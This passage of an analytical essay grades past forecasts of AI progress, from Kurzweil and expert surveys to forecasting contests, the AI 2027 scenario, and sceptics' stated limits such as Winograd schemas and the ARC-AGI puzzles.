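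A good score is also hard to define. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told the volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Splitting the text into statements also made the score harder to interpret. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for a prediction that had failed.

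Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found the same difficulties in old forecasts on many subjects. Many were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their predictions, and they seldom said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who gave each prediction a 50 percent chance, but a bad one for someone who gave each 90 percent. Usually nobody had recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, so there was nothing to compare the forecasts with.

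Kurzweil's best-known prediction about AI, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, may do better than most of his predictions about gadgets. Language models already roughly meet Turing's own five-minute standard. But the bet Kurzweil made on his prediction in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, so it is still undecided.

### Forecasts that fell due by late 2026

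Several recent forecasters gave dates that have now passed. Mitchell quotes some of the older forecasts. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects many others and grades those due by the end of 2025. The last two grades in this table are based on later evidence.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2008 | AI passes human level | Mid-2020s | Not on most definitions |
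| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million fully self-driving Teslas | 2020 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single person | 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Victor Taelin, programmer, 2024 | His company has an AI that proves theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system does more than four of a set of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right |
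| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | AI works by itself for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Right on METR's measure |
| Peter Wildeford, forecaster, 2025 | A one-gigawatt data centre is fully operational | Mid-2026 | Narrowly wrong |

Legg may have come closer than the table suggests. In 2025 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within three years, so he evidently didn't think it existed yet. If it arrives by 2028, he will have been only a few years off on a forecast made about twenty years ahead. But when dozens of people guess dates spread over a century, a few are bound to come close, so one good guess is limited evidence of skill.

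Amodei's forecast got the direction of change right, but the date was too early and the claim too broad. Taylor graded it wrong "in the relevant sense", because she didn't think lines of code were a meaningful measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That was eight months after the deadline, at a company with every reason to use AI heavily, and the reported share was still a little below what he had predicted for programming in general.

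The self-driving forecasts failed in a similar way. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but they arrived later and in far smaller numbers than Musk promised.

Schrittwieser's forecast came true months early, since METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. But that horizon is the length of task the model completes half the time, which an employer would not call a reliable day's work. Wildeford's forecast was the easiest to grade because it named a quantity that anyone could check. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts the largest operating site at about 946 megawatts, just short of one gigawatt.

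Optimistic predictions have done better in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Schmidt's prediction looks roughly right, though OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Aidan McLau made a bolder prediction, giving a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, during 2025. None did. A careful forecaster's 60 percent predictions should fail four times in ten, so this miss alone is weak evidence about his judgement.

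Taylor also graded one of her own forecasts. She had written a word puzzle that language models could not solve in 2023, and expected that in 2025 they would still fail at something similar that people find easy. She marked the forecast wrong, and said she had underestimated how much models would improve, especially once they could reason at length.

She found that most of the forecasts due in 2025 overestimated AI progress. However, she chose them for convenience, and people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to announce it. Her collection leaves out the typical researcher, who expected a moderately better chatbot and never posted about it.

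The deadlines for some of the boldest forecasts are only weeks or months away. In 2025 Musk said that an AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, then in 2026 "for sure". Anthropic expected that in late 2026 or early 2027, AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and be able to work by themselves for days or weeks.

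## How surveys and forecasting contests have done

Most famous predictions about AI come from people who chose to announce them. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date, and forecasting contests require numerical predictions that someone will check. Surveyed researchers have generally been more cautious than the famous predictors, and mostly too cautious on recent short-term questions.

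### Michie's poll of 1972

In 1972 Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the figures from his graph as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. In that case, about 27 percent chose twenty years, 31 percent chose fifty and 40 percent chose longer.

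About seven in ten expected to wait fifty years or more. The 18 people who expected human-level AI by 1992 were wrong. The 19 who chose fifty years, which meant 2022, will be off by only a few years if it arrives this decade. The other 25, who chose more than fifty years, could still be right.

Michie's poll is hard to reconcile with the story that the whole field expected thinking machines within a generation. Simon and Minsky did expect them, and people still quote their predictions because they were so bold. But Michie ran his poll 15 years after Simon's talk, when machine translation had already disappointed its funders, so it can't show what the same people would have said in 1957.

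Forecasts were more cautious still in 2006, when 123 people at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence." Only 7 percent expected it within 25 years, while 41 percent said more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never. The wording comes from the original Dartmouth proposal and is very demanding, so some of those who said never may have been thinking of emotions or consciousness rather than intellectual work.

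### Volunteered dates and survey answers

AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, taken from its cleaned collection of individual predictions. Three surveys gave a median date within the range of the statements. Three others gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later, and one gave a date 2 years earlier. AI Impacts puts the typical gap at about a decade but calls this a ballpark estimate. The 23-year gap, for example, comes from a comparison with a group that has very few people in the collection.

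People with surprising views are probably more eager to publish them, so someone who knows the field mainly from quotations will think people in it expect human-level AI sooner than they actually do.

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that by 2040 a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The mean date was later, 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the average up.

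They also asked which research approaches might contribute most, allowing several answers. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent. Neural networks got 40 percent, shortly after AlexNet's win, and 18 percent of respondents said that no method would ever achieve human-level AI. Many respondents were theorists rather than engineers, and neural networks may yet not be enough. But most respondents left out the method behind nearly all the progress of the next decade, so expert opinion seems no more reliable about methods than about dates.

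### The AI Impacts surveys

The best series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the survey with almost identical questions. The third round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added researchers from four more venues. A fourth followed in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026.

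| Survey | People in the sample | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The "every task" column gives the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The figures for the latest survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

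To calculate these dates, the researchers ask each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, and fit a smooth curve to them. They then average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. This is not the same as the typical respondent's answer. Suppose five people give HLMI chances of 90, 80, 40, 30 and 10 percent by 2047. The average is 50 percent, although three of the five think it less likely than not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060.

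A one-year change is small compared with the overall trend. In 2016 the researchers expected HLMI in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. In the collection of individual predictions, by contrast, the typical predicted wait stayed about the same for decades. The surveyed researchers were evidently reacting to what AI systems could do.

The new venues probably don't explain the big shift in 2023, because Grace and colleagues found that these venues made no notable difference to opinion. Only 10 percent of the 19,874 invitations to the 2024 survey got a reply. More worryingly, Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The companies' leaders expect much faster progress than the median expert does, so a fuller sample might have given an earlier date.

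All three revisions moved the HLMI date earlier, though the first was tiny. A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. The pattern suggests that the earlier respondents underestimated progress, but nobody can grade their dates until HLMI arrives or the dates pass.

### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people about tasks and a different 774 about occupations, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts does not mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have held much the same views, and the gap must come mostly from the difference in the questions.

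Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference between the answers to the two questions to economic deployment. But both questions told people to "think feasibility, not adoption", so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored that instruction. Grace and colleagues think that is possible, and offer several other explanations. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task".

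The order of the questions may matter too. People first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for all occupations. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. The respondents, mostly computer scientists, most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 mentions, compared with 56 for health care), though programming has since become one of the things AI does best.

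Even with the same definition, the forecast date depends on the question format. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance, and their combined estimate was 17 years, or 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their combined curve reached 50 percent after 34 years, in 2057. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and a different weighting would have moved it.

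### Milestones from the surveys

The researchers surveyed also predicted when machines would manage narrower tasks, and some of those predictions can be checked. In 2016 they expected machines to translate as well as an amateur by 2024, which was about right, and to write good high-school essays by 2026, which was about three years later than it happened.

The biggest error so far is in mathematics. In 2023 the combined forecast put the solution of a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the December 2024 survey put it at about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd warns that full validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the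 December 2024 forecast was about 28 years too late.

These answers were also inconsistent with the dates for HLMI. A machine that can do every task better than people can do mathematics better than they can, so the mathematics should come first. But the 2023 survey put it three years after HLMI, and the 2024 survey put it twelve years after. Different people answered the different questions, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Grace and colleagues also found that between 2022 and 2023 the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers do not seem to date HLMI by estimating when machines will be able to do each of the remaining tasks.

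### Contests with scores

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57 percent and the result was 67.5. The only score they overestimated, by a small amount, was on a test of whether programs could recognise images altered to fool them.

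The forecasting site Metaculus ran a larger tournament for Open Philanthropy, with questions about computing power, research papers and money as well as test scores. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy found that the combined forecasts had done only slightly better than chance. They were too low on test scores but too high on computing power and numbers of papers. Forecasters who had predicted these inputs to AI research perfectly would probably still have underestimated the test scores.

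The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared the forecasts of 80 experts with those of 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did it in July 2025. Events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 times, so one miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Across four AI questions, however, the experts gave an average of about 25 percent to what actually happened and the superforecasters only about 10 percent, so skill at forecasting elections and wars apparently did not carry over to AI.

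The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, now surveys experts and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project, and Todd, who is a member of the panel, has scored some of the forecasts, including his own:

- FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists did. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.
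- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, again well above average. AI systems reached 53 percent a year early.
- Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon for 80 percent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.

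Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. He chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article doesn't fully assess the panel's record, but his selection alone can't explain such large errors.

A separate survey of forecasts for 2025 had more mixed results. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts and judged the median about right on most tests related to AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives one case in which the median was too high. Forecasters expected a best score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, where programs have to fix real software bugs, but the actual best was 81 percent. Forecasters also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

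### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the most closely watched recent forecast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. They later stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates can put the median after the most likely year.

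Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its first year by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. At 50 percent of the predicted pace, a change the scenario expected in six months would take a year. They estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026.

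The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

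The forecasters' total also depends on how they count. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, but the median of all individual predictions gives 84 percent. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published every question and result for others to check.

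At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the events forecast for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected spending on computing power to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Because the events were expected so soon, the forecast would be wrong by only a year or two even at this slower pace.

### Who was too early and who was too late

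| Type of question | Too late (AI did better than forecast) | Close | Too early (AI did worse than forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Steinhardt's forecasters, the 2022 tournament, the AI Impacts surveys, the institute's panel | | |
| General knowledge | Steinhardt's forecasters | | |
| Programming | The institute's panel, on LiveCodeBench Pro | | The survey for 2025 and Kokotajlo and colleagues, on SWE-bench |
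| Length of tasks | The institute's panel | Kokotajlo and colleagues, by their model | Kokotajlo and colleagues, by their published graph |
| Company revenue | The survey for 2025, superforecasters | Kokotajlo and colleagues | |
| Computing power and research papers | | | Metaculus forecasters |
| GDP and employment | | Most forecasters | |
| Human-level AI | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

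Surveys and contests have generally underestimated progress, while most predictions for 2025 in Jessica Taylor's collection overestimated it. This is probably because people volunteered the predictions in Taylor's collection, while the contests asked every participant the same questions. Both results fit Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

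### From test scores to human-level AI

The recent misses are related, so they are weaker evidence that predicted dates for human-level AI are too late than a dozen independent misses would be. Todd says that in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so everyone who had made that assumption underestimated mathematics, programming and revenue at once. If the trend had ended, the same people would have overestimated all three.

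He also mistakenly expected equal gains in percentage points, a mathematical error that others may have shared. When scores on a test are still low, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so this assumption makes forecasts much too low. Correcting it improves forecasts of test scores, but it doesn't help with forecasts of human-level AI, which has no percentage scale.

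Tests are also where AI is most likely to do well, because they have definite answers and are therefore easy to train for. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach top scores on leading tests within two years of the tests' release. AI could therefore beat every forecast of test scores while still struggling with a new office job. Revenue growth is better evidence of practical usefulness, since customers are paying for AI, but they may be paying for a few things it does extremely well.

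Two forecasters can agree on every AI test score for the next two years and still disagree about human-level AI. One might think that scaling will lead to it by 2030, and the other that it needs an idea nobody has had yet. Their short-term forecasts would get identical marks, which wouldn't help decide between their views. The 2022 tournament offers some direct evidence of this problem, because people's accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks.

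Short-term trends would also become a poor guide if AI sped up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If that speed lasted, progress a forecaster expected to take ten years would take five.

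When Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2027 scenario, graded the scenario in February 2026, his median date for the full automation of programming was 2029. By November he again expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Outsiders can't easily judge whether METR's findings justify such a change, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors.

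## Whether the stated limits held and new paradigms removed them

Sceptics also make predictions, usually about what AI will be unable to do. These deserve the same grading as the optimists' predictions, based on what was claimed, when, and what happened. Most things don't happen in any given year, so a prediction that AI won't do something by next December will usually be right, and it deserves credit only if well-informed people expected otherwise. A prediction that AI will never do something is much riskier, because a single success would prove it wrong.

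### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of paired sentences. One pair begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends with either "large" or "small". The word "it" refers to the trophy if the ending is "large" and to the suitcase if the ending is "small". Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after a similar example by Terry Winograd. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always choosing the nearest noun, will be right only half the time.

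Levesque thought a program would need a good deal of knowledge about the world to pass the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which people should score close to 100 percent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance at a contest in 2016. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5 percent with a language model in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1 percent that November.

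In their 2022 history of the Winograd schema test, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and their co-authors concluded that a program can solve the schemas without having common sense. Davis had written most of the original sentences. Douglas Hofstadter had warned him of this outcome by email in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the test's proposers whether they would be convinced of a program's intelligence if it passed. They were not convinced when programs later did.

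Hofstadter was right that success wouldn't settle the argument, but only partly right about how it would come. The winning programs were trained on similar problems, as he expected, but only after they had learned from huge amounts of ordinary text. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 88 percent right without being trained specially on such problems. Many of the test sentences had been on the web for years, so some may have been in its training data. Even so, much of the success evidently came from general training, which nobody had designed to beat this test.

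### An object on a table

Yann LeCun gave a more exact limit in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He believed that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explained this.

ChatGPT, released that November, could answer the question correctly. OpenAI had collected most of its training text before the interview, so the model probably hadn't copied the answer from people discussing LeCun's example. In this case, text did contain the information LeCun had said was missing, although he could fairly reply that one right answer is poor evidence of physical understanding.

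In the same interview he said that machines had less common sense than a house cat. Nobody can grade that claim, because there is no agreed test that a cat would pass and a language model would fail for lack of common sense.

A similar argument about pictures led to a bet. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E often mixed up the parts of a scene, for example by giving one character's hat to another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a reader called Vitor thought the problem was fundamental, because getting such scenes right required a real internal world model. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought a slightly better language model would fix most of the mistakes, and expected them to go away with a few months of research. They bet on whether the best image generator of June 2025 could get at least three of five odd scenes right.

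Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 but had to withdraw the claim. He won in 2025 with the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Vitor was therefore wrong about the limit, though overcoming it took longer than the few months Alexander had claimed. Alexander also claimed in the title of his post that size solves such flubs. The bet can't establish this, because GPT-4o produces images by a different method from DALL-E's, so the builders had changed more than the size.

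### Marcus's bets

Marcus has offered dated bets on his doubts more often than most sceptics. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's suggestion that AGI would probably exist by 2029. In 2024 Marcus offered another bet, against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk accepted neither bet. Marcus was right about 2025 on most definitions, and he earns some credit because Musk and others had publicly predicted the opposite. The 2029 prediction is still unresolved.

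Marcus did find a betting opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-quality discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

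As a pure gamble, these odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). By January 2025, the 54 people who had forecast the result on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance. Marcus needs only slightly more than a 9 percent chance of winning for the bet to favor him, so he can have the better side of it and still be wrong about AI.

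Marcus's broader diagnosis is harder to grade. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after GPT-2, he conceded that newer models had stopped making many of the mistakes he had pointed out, but he still blamed the remaining ones on the lack of a world model. Without a list of mistakes that a world model would prevent, any new mistake seems to confirm this diagnosis and no success counts against it.

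### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a set of predictions that he has promised to grade until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

Both judgements can be true because of the way Brooks scores his predictions. If he says something will happen no earlier than 2028 and it never happens, the prediction counts as correct. Someone could get a perfect score by saying this about everything. Brooks's record is still informative, because in 2018 many companies were promising driverless taxis within two or three years and he was far closer to the truth.

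Brooks graded seven more of his predictions ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted in August 2026. One was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 large US cities before 2028. Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Another of Brooks's taxi predictions has held up less well. He wrote that no service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo has offered roughly this to the public in San Francisco since 2024. Brooks classes such cases as "hemming and hawing", because people help the cars remotely and he had meant cars that needed no such help.

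Brooks has good evidence that human help matters. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They sent so many requests for human confirmation that some blocked junctions while they waited. But in August, Brooks agreed to count services like Waymo's towards his 50-city prediction. If the same rule applies to his 2032 prediction, that prediction failed about eight years early, yet he still lists it as open.

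He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone would already have published papers about it. He counts the prediction as correct because language models took off in 2023 and rest on a 2017 paper. He was right about the timing but not the method, since at the start of 2023 he had thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI.

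### Driving and housework

Some stated limits still hold. In March 2024, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI systems couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours, or clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. Nobody has publicly shown a system doing either. Waymo's cars drive well, but they have driven 200 million miles, over 100,000 times the 1,500 miles a learner covers in 50 hours at 30 miles an hour.

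That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference. As LeCun himself stresses, a teenager has spent years watching how objects move before she starts learning to drive. A fairer test would be to train a model on a lot of video first and then give it 20 hours of driving.

Household robots are further behind. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home, and in August 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration. He says humanoid robots perform in tidy sets with wide walkways, while real homes have stairs, clutter and people. He knows the subject well, since he co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But he now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids.

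Other people had chosen the same kind of task. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* included a robot that could put away dishes without breaking any, in less than 120 percent of the time a person takes. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected domestic robots in 2026 to be "all demo and very little product".

These limits would delay HLMI more than human-level AI, because HLMI includes physical work. But a system that needs 100,000 times as much practice as a person may also be slow to learn an unfamiliar office job.

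### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet's grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are now called ARC-AGI-1. In one puzzle, the examples show green lines on a black grid, and the solution is to colour every area enclosed by the lines yellow. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on the context.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore each game and infer its rules and goal (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players lose points for using more actions than people typically need.

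| Test | Human results | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles | About 20% in a 2020 contest | 88% (o3, December 2024), 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each puzzle | Under 5% | 24% (best contest entry, 2025), 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 0.5% | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

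The human results for the later tests mean that each puzzle or game is solvable by someone, not that a typical adult would solve them all. The 64 percent average for ARC-AGI-1, from a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, is closer to what a typical adult would score.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* because Astra was tested with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. In this harness, the model can carry forward notes that it writes for itself, but it loses the hidden reasoning behind them. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its models to keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress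 long histories.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It also criticises TNW's own comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness.

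Other models may also have scored low partly because they kept losing what they had worked out. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported a large gain for Sol from the same two features. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain, saying that the software vendor's harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. ARC Prize has not published a check of that figure, and the vendor is advertising its product.

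The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the adapter score is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. Before launching the test, ARC Prize's researchers thought AI would keep needing more actions than people even when it won, and this result refuted that prediction.

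### Eight limits graded

| Who and when | Stated limit | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque, 2011 | Solving Winograd schemas takes common sense | Programs passed 90% in 2019, and Davis and Marcus now reject the premise |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up point before 2032 | Wrong if Waymo counts |
| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | Right |
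| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with its table | Wrong within a year |
| Vitor, 2022 | Image generators need a real world model to get complex scenes right | Lost the bet in 2025 |
| LeCun, March 2024 | AI cannot learn to drive in 20 hours | Still holds |
| Marcus, 2024 | No AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Right on most definitions |
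| ARC Prize, 2026 | AI will need more actions than people in unfamiliar games | Wrong within about six months |

Most of the limits that failed concerned language, pictures or games on a screen, while two of the three that held concern physical skills. Eight examples are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and they include only claims specific enough to grade. But the pattern fits Moravec's paradox. A likely explanation, though still a conjecture, is that developers can collect text cheaply and replay a computer game millions of times, but can do neither with housework.

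### Has AGI arrived?

Some researchers think AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the language models of the time had crossed the important threshold by being general at all, despite their many flaws. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in Nature, that it does. They pointed out that nobody requires a person to be perfect, or an expert in everything, to count as intelligent.

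ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real work. Marcus denied in September 2026 that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI still felt about a decade away.

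Much of this dispute is about how to define human-level AI. Chen and colleagues require roughly the breadth and depth of an individual person's abilities. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the driving example alone shows that AI can't do this yet. HLMI has not arrived either, because robots can't do most physical jobs.

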